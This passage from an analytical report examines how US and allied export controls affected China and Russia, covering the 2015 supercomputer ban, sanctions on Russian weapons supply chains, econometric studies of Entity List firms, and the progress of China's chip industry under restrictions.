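| September 2017 | A quarter of the upgrade is in place | |

The programmers' start date also shows that work on the new 260-core processor began before February, since nobody could have designed it, manufactured it and built a pilot system in the few months since then. The same designers' earlier, smaller machine, Sunway BlueLight, had already used 16-core Chinese chips in 2011.

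The United States delayed one Chinese machine of about 100 petaflops, but not China's first machine of that size. China lost perhaps 40 petaflops of extra capacity for a year or two. If Washington aimed to hold back nuclear weapons research, even this effect was limited, because Tianhe-2 kept running on the Intel chips it already had.

TaihuLight's ranking exaggerated its usefulness. Its processor could do about 22 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 7 for Knights Landing, so programs that used a lot of data left it idle. Dongarra's *International HPC Activities*, a 2016 briefing for the US Energy Department, reports that the machine reached only 0.3 percent of its peak speed on HPCG, a test that resembles many scientific programs more closely than Linpack does. Ten people adapted one climate model to the machine, and the program grew from 20,000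 lines of code to 100,000. An embargo can cause difficulties like these for years after the target has matched the banned product's specifications.

The ban seems to have had more influence on what China did next. Qian listed "self-controllable technologies" among the aims of the next national programme and called this a lesson of the embargo. The programme was to build an exascale (1,000-petaflop) computer with domestic processors. Dongarra summed up the new Chinese attitude as "anything but from the US". But planning for the programme had started in 2014, and Chinese policy had favoured domestic processors for years, so the ban probably strengthened an existing preference.

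A vice president of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, told Scientific Computing World in 2015 that domestic processors were for national strategic projects and that Sugon would keep using Intel and AMD chips for its ordinary business. US technology denial had created only a small protected market for Chinese suppliers.

In April 2021 the United States also added TaihuLight's makers, the Wuxi centre and the Shanghai institute that had designed its SW26010 processor, to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2021). By then the Sunway line was well established, and its designers went on to build an exascale successor with a similar architecture (The Next Platform).

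### Controls on Russia since 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than thirty other governments restricted exports of chips, machine tools and other goods that Russia's arms industry needed. They aimed to impose the cost and delay that Sullivan described that September. Even if Russia eventually built as many missiles as it wanted, a year's delay would leave its air force with fewer to fire at Ukrainian power stations in the meantime.

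Russia was badly exposed to technology denial because its weapons relied on foreign components. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, covered 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. It identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component in them, most from American companies.

The value of Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" recovered quickly. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Many of the goods came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

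But Russia got less for its money. The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (2025) found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. If Russia had faced the same 87 percent price increase on all its battlefield goods in 2023, spending 10 percent less would have bought only about half as much. This calculation is rough because the estimates cover different years and suppliers, but it shows that import values can understate the fall in the quantity of goods Russia received.

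A large mark-up on parts can add little to the cost of a weapon. If foreign components make up 5 percent of the cost of a missile and their price rises by 87 percent, the missile costs only about 4 percent more, which a government at war will pay. Shortages matter more than prices here because a missile with one missing chip doesn't work.

Russian weapons output rose sharply despite the controls. RUSI estimated that Kh-101 cruise missile production went from 56 in 2021 to more than 400 in 2023. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month. The missile figures are the better test of the controls, because a simple artillery shell needs no advanced electronics.

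These figures show that Russia greatly expanded its output despite the controls. Because it had moved its economy onto a war footing, it might have built even more without them, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more. The price data are therefore the strongest evidence that the controls worked tactically, and there is little sign that they reduced Russia's output enough to change the course of the war.

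### Comparing the cases

| | Nuclear controls | 2015 supercomputer ban | Controls on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the technology | Basic centrifuge from the 1960s | Intel's newest accelerators | Mostly ordinary chips, many of them old designs |
| Number of suppliers | Few for complete plants, many for parts | One for Xeon Phi, but other designs could do the job | Very many, some outside the coalition |
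| Target's skills | From weak (Libya) to strong (India) | Strong in chip design, weaker in software | Strong in weapons, weak in chips |
| Use of the time gained | Sanctions, talks and inspections | None that depended on the delay | Ukraine's defence and Western arms deliveries |

Determined countries with good engineers got past the nuclear controls, even though those controls would rate well on Goswami's matrix, which sorts denial regimes by supply-chain control and allied cooperation. Libya failed even after it had found a supplier. The length of a delay seems to depend more on the target's skills than on the number of suppliers, at least once the design is old.

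New technology is harder to copy, but it also loses its value faster. Even a short delay to a rival's advanced machine is therefore of some value if the country imposing the delay is ready to use the time. The United States was not ready when it imposed its ban in 2015. American laboratories had already planned their own machines of more than 100 petaflops for 2017 and 2018, and the ban did not bring them forward.

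The supercomputer case resembles today's chip controls most closely in the target's skills, but Washington withheld much less in 2015. It blocked sales of finished accelerators to NUDT but let Chinese chip factories buy most of the foreign machines needed to make them. TaihuLight's processor was made on a 28 nm process, well behind the most advanced available. The October 2022 rules restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

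## Statistical studies of firms

*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei's spending on research and development (R&D) rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19 percent a year. Washington put the company on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei's R&D spending reached 161.5 billion yuan in 2022, but its growth after 2018 was only about 12 percent a year, so the listing may have slowed that growth rather than spurred it.

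Economists have compared large numbers of Chinese firms that lost access to American technology with similar firms that did not, because one company's history cannot show how it would have fared had it kept access. Some find that the affected firms became more innovative, while others find that they became less innovative or simply smaller.

### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a control affects one group of firms but not a similar group. After it begins, the affected firms go from 10 patents a year to 16, while the others go from 8 to 12. The affected firms gained 6 patents and the others gained 4, so the method attributes the remaining 2 to the control:

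(16 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 2.

Economists use the unaffected firms to estimate how the affected firms would have done without the export control. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have grown by the same amount without the control, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Economists can check whether the groups moved together before the control, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

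The estimated effect can even depend on whether growth is compared in amounts or percentages. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the control, the affected firms would have reached 15 patents, and the control's effect would be 1 patent rather than 2.

### The 2007 China rule

Liu and colleagues studied a rule that BIS issued in June 2007. It required a licence for certain goods that had not needed one before, if the exporter knew or should have known the goods were for military use in China. A draft from July 2006 covered 77 types of product. After companies commented, BIS reviewed each item's military uses, the size of American exports, and foreign availability (whether China could get the item from another country). It dropped 18 product types and kept 59.

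The economists compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled product types before 2007 with those that had imported some of the 18 types BIS dropped, but none of the 59. The sample covered more than 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013.

The rule did not formally restrict sales to civilian customers, but many American exporters could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties and avoided risky sales altogether. Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so they did not make up the loss elsewhere.

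The affected firms then increased their R&D spending by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent, relative to the comparison group. They filed more patents on unrelated subjects as well as on the controlled technologies, so they were trying to do more than replace what they had lost. The increase in patenting lasted until the data ended, six years after the rule.

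Liu and colleagues also found an increase in the patents that the Chinese authorities went on to grant. They checked these because critics of Chinese patent statistics might suspect that the firms were just copying foreign inventions, and Chinese law has since 2008 ruled out patents on anything already known abroad.

The percentages exaggerate the change. Before 2007, only about 32 percent of the firms did any R&D in a given year, and 12 percent applied for any patents. A firm that goes from no research to some has no meaningful percentage increase. The economists therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. The result then depends on the unit of measurement. If a firm goes from spending nothing to spending 100,000 yuan, its value on this scale rises by 5.3 when the data are in thousands of yuan, but by only 0.1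 when they are in millions.

The simpler figures are easier to trust. The rule raised the share of firms doing any R&D by 3.6 percentage points and the share applying for patents by 2.8 points. These increases are worthwhile, but most of the affected firms still did no research and filed no patents.

The result for R&D is also less secure than the one for patents. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in patents held up, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, meaning it could easily have been due to chance. A third method needed complete records for every firm and so used a much smaller sample. The effects were about the same size, but several were not significant.

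China's industrial policy may explain some of the increase, since semiconductors were among the controlled goods and Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency in them. Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences between counties, for tariffs and for state ownership, but this would not remove the effect of extra support for the controlled technologies.

The economists also studied domestic suppliers of the controlled goods. Patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 percent among suppliers to the affected firms, but from a base of only about 0.02 applications per supplier per year. The increase was about 0.07, or one extra application a year for every fourteen suppliers. The economists identified suppliers from 2014 tax invoices because earlier ones were not available. If importers had switched to the most innovative local suppliers after 2007, those suppliers would appear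 in the sample partly because they were innovative.

Although the affected firms innovated more, their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. In *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China’s Innovation Surge*, a Harvard article about this research, Blanding and Wen (2026) warn that export controls can produce the breakthroughs they are meant to prevent. But the study itself leaves open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

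### What happens to firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List can cut a company off from nearly all American goods and technology. Most studies of firms on the list report results less favorable to China than those for the 2007 rule.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), draws on a sample of about 28,000 Chinese firms that filed patents regularly between 2006 and 2021. Of these, 182 were on the US Entity List or belonged to a listed group. The paper compares firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent. The fall was 14.0 percent when applications were weighted by later citations, so patent quality seems to have suffered too.

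Lost markets probably explain only a small part of the fall in patenting. A company that cannot sell abroad has less reason to patent there, but the main count includes each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it.

All of the decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before their listing, and these firms did less joint work with Americans afterwards. Listed firms without American partners did not file fewer patents, and by some measures they filed more. This fits the Bucy task force's view that people learn more from each other than from products. It also suggests that listing can affect a firm by cutting it off from collaborators, even if the firm finds another way to buy the goods.

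Among firms that were still patenting, those with the largest stocks of earlier patents in their industry had a smaller fall in total and high-technology patents, but not in international ones. Listing therefore seems to do the least damage to research at the firms that US officials presumably worry about most.

Hayakawa and Yang looked at R&D spending instead of patents. They used data on manufacturing and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2015 and 2022, and matched companies that the US government listed from 2018 onwards with similar unlisted ones. They found no significant change in R&D spending in the year of listing or the year after. They also found that the listed companies' total assets fell by about 6 percent, but this result disappeared when they used a second method.

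The fall in assets could explain why some earlier studies found that listed firms became more "R&D-intensive". A company with assets of 100 that spends 5 on R&D has an intensity of 5 percent. If its assets shrink to 94 and its R&D spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3 percent.

Government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 percent, mainly for those that faced a presumption of denial. Companies with a better chance of getting licences built up their inventories. Either response could have kept research going for a while. If subsidies did so, the Chinese government bore a real cost that the unchanged R&D figures don't show, which is the kind of tactical effect the controls' supporters expect. *Economics and Politics* published a version of the paper as *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026).

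Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change, but they followed few listed companies for a short time and could easily have missed a modest rise or fall.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports the largest losses. The three researchers work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, and MITRE funded the study. They used a commercial database that covers private and publicly traded companies from 2012 to 2024. They found that, on average over the five years after listing, a firm's revenue fell by 58 percent, its number of employees by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent, compared with unlisted firms. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, although the five-year figure includes only firms listed before 2020.

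Even so, the firms' solvency did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes firms smaller but does not usually put them out of business. The evidence that firms shrink is much stronger than the evidence that they survive. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data to include. Each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so a company that collapsed in the second year could not have been in the sample.

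The losses may also overstate the damage to China. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically track listed firms that moved their business into new companies. When Huawei sold its Honor phone business, for example, that business dropped out of Huawei's accounts even though its engineers stayed in China.

Other studies find that listing encourages innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four that report more patents, more R&D or better innovation performance among listed firms. A Chinese study of high-technology companies from 2010 to 2020 found that American restrictions raised patent applications by an average of 57.6 percent and the cost of innovation by nearly 40 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output*.

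### Why the results differ

| Study | American measure | Firms and years | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Licences for certain goods, 2007 | Over 10,000 importers, 2000–2013 | Importers of goods that BIS dropped from the draft | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 182 listed firms among about 28,000, 2006–2021 | Unlisted firms with similar patent records | Patents down 9.9% |
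| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Publicly traded companies, 2015–2022 | Similar unlisted companies | No significant change in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 listed firms, 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, solvency unchanged |

Under the 2007 American controls, a typical affected firm lost some imported goods but kept its other suppliers, its American customers and its research partners. The goods were fairly ordinary, since BIS had previously let exporters ship them to China without a licence. A firm in this position can redesign its product or pay a local company to make the missing part. By contrast, a listed firm may lose components, software and colleagues at the same time, and other customers may avoid it because they now consider it risky.

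The length of time each study covers also matters. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule, which is long enough for a firm to hire engineers and to develop and patent an invention. Hayakawa and Yang followed firms for one year after the year of listing, and stockpiles can last that long.

Firms also came to be in each group differently. BIS chose goods in 2007, and a firm was affected if it happened to import them. With the Entity List, Washington chooses the firms, and it is likely to choose those that look dangerous. If officials can see that a company is about to make a breakthrough that its patent record does not yet show, an unlisted company with the same record is a poor match. Without the listing, the listed firm would have done better than its match, so comparing the two would understate the harm.

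Finally, the studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues count both invention patents and utility models, which protect smaller improvements, while Cao and colleagues count only invention patents. This difference cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in granted invention patents. R&D and revenue can also move separately. A company that has lost half its sales may protect its research budget because it needs new products to recover.

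Albertson and colleagues found large falls in revenue soon after listing, while Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in total income. Differences between the companies they studied may partly explain the disagreement. Albertson and colleagues' listed firms had about 640 employees on average, and many had no access to the stock market. Hayakawa and Yang also counted every traded company in a listed group as listed, although BIS's restrictions did not automatically extend to affiliates at the time. If many of these companies could still buy American goods, including them would make the average effect look smaller.

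Together, the results suggest that a firm tends to do more research when it loses goods it can eventually replace, and less when it loses its research collaborators. The results offer little support for the idea that listing a company makes it stronger.

### The firms that supply the targets

The studies agree much more about upstream firms, which supply the targets with components or ideas. The 2007 study's findings on suppliers are consistent with those of Cao and colleagues, who found that patents rose modestly in technology fields that patents in the sanctioned fields had often cited. Patents fell in downstream fields, which relied on inventions from the sanctioned ones.

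In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) reached a similar conclusion about companies. Listed firms and those downstream of them suffered, while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, New York Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that listed Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones.

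These studies use different data and define "upstream" differently, so their agreement is good evidence that local suppliers gain from a protected market. The suppliers' gains matter more for strategic effectiveness than the fate of the listed firm. If Washington weakens a Chinese chipmaker but strengthens the companies that make its tools, the chipmaker's competitors can buy those tools too.

### From firms to a country

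These results do not show how much more or less innovative China became. Difference-in-differences measures how the gap between two groups of firms changed, and that gap can change even if the national total stays the same.

Suppose a listed company loses 10 orders and its unlisted rival picks them all up. The listed company is down 10 and the rival is up 10, so comparing the two gives an effect of −20, although China as a whole has lost no orders. Similarly, if 50 engineers leave unaffected firms to work on substitutes at affected ones, the comparison will show a large increase in research even though the country has the same number of engineers. The money for the subsidies that Hayakawa and Yang observed might also have otherwise paid for research at other firms.

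Studies can also understate the damage if their comparison group includes unlisted firms that the restrictions harmed. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers with a listed customer became more likely to drop their unlisted Chinese customers too, ending 50 to 75 percent more of those relationships than similar suppliers did. The suppliers probably feared further restrictions or thought the goods would reach the listed firm anyway. Cao and colleagues found that patents also fell among unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields as listed ones.

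Patents are a poor measure of capability too. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patent applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, but few people would say the country became eleven times as capable. A company that replaces an imported pump with its own patented version may end up with a worse pump. Han and colleagues found that separation from American technology led Chinese firms to patent more but earn less profit, which they describe as costly reinvention of the wheel.

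A firm that recreates existing technology still learns how to make it. The 2007 study comes closest to showing whether such skills later benefit the firm, but its data end in 2013, and patents alone cannot show whether a factory can make a good chip at a reasonable price.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues also measured the cost to American companies. They looked at 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS put a Chinese customer of an American supplier on one of its restricted lists. The share prices of the 156 suppliers involved fell 2.5 percent more than general stock market movements would explain, a total loss of $130 billion in market value.

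The fall in the suppliers' market value reflects investors' estimate of the damage to all future profits, not a single year's loss. Investors may have overestimated the damage or included the risk that Beijing would retaliate. But the suppliers also had lower revenue, lower profitability and fewer employees than similar firms. They did not find new customers at home or in allied countries over the next three years. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that most of them did not abandon their long-term plans.

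CSIS's *Collateral Damage* mistakenly attributes the whole $130 billion in losses to the chip rules of October 2022. The figure covers losses across many industries and more than a decade of listings. CSIS also reports that an index of American chip shares fell by 8 percent after the rules were announced and later recovered. The recovery does not prove that the controls cost nothing, since demand for AI chips was rising at the same time.

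The same problem affects the most reassuring study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which found no harm to innovation across thirty chip companies. It compared the companies' R&D spending in the two years before and after each round of controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules increased their R&D spending by 68 percent, and the others by 27 percent. After Washington listed Huawei in 2019, both groups increased R&D spending by about 30 percent, and patents grew somewhat faster at the affected companies.

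The evidence does not establish that the 2022 controls caused the extra research. Washington restricted the chips and tools that AI developers wanted most, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. CSIS itself gives this as a possible explanation. Without the controls, their R&D might have risen by 80 percent, or by the same 68 percent if they were already selling everything they could make. The sample also includes only companies that belonged to a leading chip index in September 2024, after the period studied, so it may leave out companies that had done badly.

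The study does show that the "death spiral" of falling sales and research that *Collateral Damage* describes as a worst case had not begun by 2024. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) still projects such losses, using an economic model to estimate the growth that American chipmakers would forgo, and recommends keeping the controls to a minimum. Such a model can cover a longer future period than two years of accounts, but its results depend on assumptions about lost sales.

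Losses for makers of chipmaking equipment may have come later. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS research described in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). Chinese factories were probably buying tools early because they expected further controls. The threat of controls may have helped American toolmakers during those years while reducing their later sales.

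Other countries' companies gained as well. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in monthly trade data that American restrictions reduced American chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers of listed Chinese firms also increased their revenue. Dallas described this loss of business to foreign competitors. Because of it, the costs to American companies are a poor measure of how much a control has hurt China.

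### Napoleon's blockade and China's rare-earth quotas

Two natural experiments, in which an outside event cut off supplies to some places or industries more than others, give a better idea of how long such effects can last. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade disrupted trade with Britain. British yarn became much harder to get in northern France than in the south. Regions more protected from British competition adopted spinning machines faster. Liu and colleagues note that the blockade had persistent effects on French industrial development.

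This is the best evidence here that a temporary cutoff can permanently strengthen the target. But the blockade mainly kept out yarn, and French manufacturers already knew about machine spinning, so they needed customers more than technology. Chinese makers of ordinary chip tools were in a similar position before the American controls. A Chinese company trying to build an EUV machine lacks the technology itself, which a protected market does much less to provide.

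Laura Alfaro and colleagues studied a case in which China, usually the target of denial, imposed it. After Beijing cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, new sources of supply appeared elsewhere. Industries that used a lot of rare earths innovated more, and Albertson and colleagues add that these industries exported more from countries outside China. The response was worldwide, so it is hard to attribute to a subsidy programme in one country.

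Yet in 2025 China restricted rare earths again, and American manufacturers still needed them badly enough for the US government to relax some of its own controls. The world still depended on Chinese rare earths, though less than it would have without fifteen years of innovation.

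## The record of China's chip industry

Engineers can judge a chip factory more directly by taking apart one of its chips than by studying patents. They buy a phone, cut through its processor and measure the wires and transistors under an electron microscope.

Huawei's Kirin phone processors are the most revealing to examine because Huawei was at the frontier when Washington cut it off. In 2020 it was among the first customers, alongside Apple, for the 5 nm process of the Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker. TSMC's deliveries to Huawei ended late that year. Huawei then used chips from the American company Qualcomm in its best phones but could buy only versions without 5G, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei's own processors returned in late 2023, this time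 made by SMIC.

### SMIC's chips without EUV

STEEL Team and colleagues took apart the Kirin 9030, a chip that Huawei launched in late 2025 and SMIC made on N+3, its newest process. They compared it with a cheap phone chip that TSMC had made on N6, a process of the same class. Because TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted and SMIC could not, the comparison gives some idea of how far the controls set a factory back.

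SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process, but it needs more manufacturing steps to do so. SMIC appears to make its finest wiring with a kind of multi-patterning that starts from coarse printed lines. The factory coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, which leaves two lines of film. SMIC does this twice to get four lines from each original, while N6 wiring needs at most one doubling.

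Small losses at each extra step add up. If each critical step succeeded on 99 percent of chips, ten layers with one such step each would leave about 90 percent of the chips working, and ten layers with three steps each would leave about 74 percent. These numbers are invented, since SMIC does not publish its yields. SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm by mid-2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

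The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier, but it is less efficient. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, so it does more than five times as much work with the same energy. SMIC's process explains only part of the gap, because Huawei's core designs are also a few generations old.

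TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from a rival laboratory, found SMIC's N+3 process well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's best processor of 2025 was therefore made on a less advanced process than its best processor of 2020. The counterfactual is unusually easy to guess here. Huawei would probably still be buying the same generation of chips as Apple if not for the controls, which have set it back several years.

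It is harder to guess how SMIC would have done without the restrictions. It gained Huawei, a demanding customer that would otherwise have stayed with TSMC, but it still seems to have fallen further behind TSMC. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, four years after TSMC began making them. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production in 2020, and more than six years later SMIC still has no real equivalent. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with its next generation, but that each further step without EUV will be harder and more expensive than the last.

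SMIC's business is still thriving. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 90.8 percent of that came from China, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). At that rate, SMIC's annual revenue would be about a tenth of TSMC's in 2025. Huawei has shipped 100 million Kirin chips since 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026). China has replaced the phone chips it lost, but the replacements are slower and use more power.

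### LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei announced *LogicFolding*, another way to work around the lack of EUV. A factory that cannot make transistors much smaller can stack them instead. LogicFolding splits a block of circuitry between two layers of silicon and bonds the layers face to face, with millions of tiny connections. Signals then travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across. A chip spends much of its energy sending signals along wires, so shorter wires should make it faster and more efficient.

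Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September. According to Huawei's own figures, reported by Chinese state media in *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (Global Times, 2026), density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre and performance rose by 42 percent. A paper by Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, reports that the new chip runs cooler than its flat predecessor, despite the concern that stacked chips would overheat (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*).

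Huawei's density figure is a poor guide to its distance from the frontier. Huawei divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer, so stacking raises the figure even if the transistors don't get smaller. STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to an American accelerator design, AMD's MI450X, and got a theoretical 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

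A teardown also raises doubts about how much logic Huawei has folded. Downing (2026) reports in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower layer of the Kirin 9050 Pro is mostly cache memory and input-output circuits. AMD already sells chips that stack memory on a processor, so Huawei's first product may be less new than the announcement suggested. Qualcomm's reported decision to license the patents suggests that the technique is still useful, but TSMC's customers can also stack chips, using better layers.

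Huawei also says that the new chip contains nothing made in the United States (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). This claim is about components and does not mean that China could have made the chip alone, since SMIC's 7 nm production has relied on ASML's lithography machines (CSIS, *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*).

### Who sells AI chips in China

Nearly every recent report on market share for AI accelerators in China is based on one study by the market research firm IDC, which covers the first half of 2026 and which Reuters saw that October. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of the study.

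| Company | Share of units | Units shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | |
| Cambricon | 5% | |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | |
| Hygon | 3% | |

Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year, or by about 530,000 chips. Huawei's had risen by at most about 270,000, enough to replace about half of Nvidia's loss. Smaller Chinese companies also grew, and nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier.

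People often contrast these shares with the 95 percent that Nvidia once held. That figure comes from an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). He had a reason to emphasise the loss, and his figure may not cover the same market as IDC's.

IDC counts chips regardless of how powerful they are, so a weak accelerator that runs finished models counts as much as a strong one that trains new models. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese makers hold more than half the market by another count, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

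It is also unclear which chips Nvidia was selling. The head of BIS said in July that exports of the H200 had been minimal, so most of the 678,000 chips must have been other models. IDC did not say whether the total includes the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Washington does not allow China to buy. If so, part of Nvidia's remaining share is leakage, meaning restricted technology that reaches the target despite the controls.

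American restrictions are only one cause of the shift. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also mentions Beijing's promotion of local chips and its requirement that companies get approval to import Nvidia's.

Chinese chipmakers could probably sell more accelerators if they could get them made. At least 15 of them want space on SMIC's 7 nm production lines, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider access to those lines a more immediate limit than the ability to design chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. SMIC therefore does not lack customers, but the overall figure is a poor measure of how full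 the 7 nm lines are, because most of its capacity is for older chips.

According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on government orders. Hua Hong may soon be able to make chips with these processes, which would make controls that target SMIC by name less effective.

### Memory and design software

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking ordinary memory chips. The Kirin 9030 phones give some indication of China's progress in making the ordinary chips. Some of the phones contained Samsung memory of a generation that has been in volume production since 2022. Others contained memory from the Chinese company CXMT that was roughly one generation older.

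The one-generation gap is much smaller than the gap in logic chips, which fits Triolo's view that memory is a good place for Chinese suppliers to start. But high-bandwidth memory also requires stacking the chips, which is a separate skill. The maker has to run thousands of vertical connections through each chip, and one bad chip can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of surviving, only 66 percent of the stacks work. So CXMT's phone memory shows that China can make the main component of high-bandwidth memory, but not that it can produce the stacks cheaply or in large numbers.

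Chip designers use software to arrange billions of transistors and check that the result will work. American companies also lead the market for this software. Huawei has designed several generations of Kirin chips without current American tools, using tools that it and Chinese universities built. Researchers at Peking University have made a prototype design tool for LogicFolding, which ordinary design software cannot handle.

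The Kirin 9030's design does show some limitations. TSMC offers N6 customers two sets of basic circuit blocks, one compact and one fast, and designers usually mix them. The Kirin uses only one set, according to the teardown. STEEL Team and colleagues think this is probably because SMIC has fewer customers and Chinese design tools are limited. Still, Washington's restrictions on design software seem to have held Huawei back less than its other restrictions.

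### Chipmaking equipment

Chinese toolmakers have advanced fastest with the simplest tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated their shares of world sales from revenue that companies reported to TechInsights.

| Tool | What it does | Chinese share, 2024 | Change since 2019 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and discrete testers | Check simple chips | 69% | +24 |
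| Dry etching | Cuts the printed pattern into the wafer | 11% | +9 |
| Physical vapour deposition | Coats the wafer with thin films | 10% | +9 |
| i-line lithography | Prints coarse patterns for older chips | 4% | Little change |
| Atomic layer deposition | Builds films one layer of atoms at a time | Under 1% | No gain |

These numbers leave out tools that a company makes only for itself, so they may miss work by Huawei and its affiliates. They also measure shares of the world market, although Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home. CSIS estimated that in 2023 Chinese firms supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment but 9.6 percent of what factories in China bought. The investment research firm Bernstein put their share in China at 15 percent.

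Lithography machines have been by far the hardest chipmaking tools to replace. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, delivered China's first five immersion DUV machines in July 2026 and that a factory is now testing them for 28 nm production. Immersion machines hold a layer of water under the lens to print finer lines. The maker plans to build about 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts the five machines with 130 a year at ASML.

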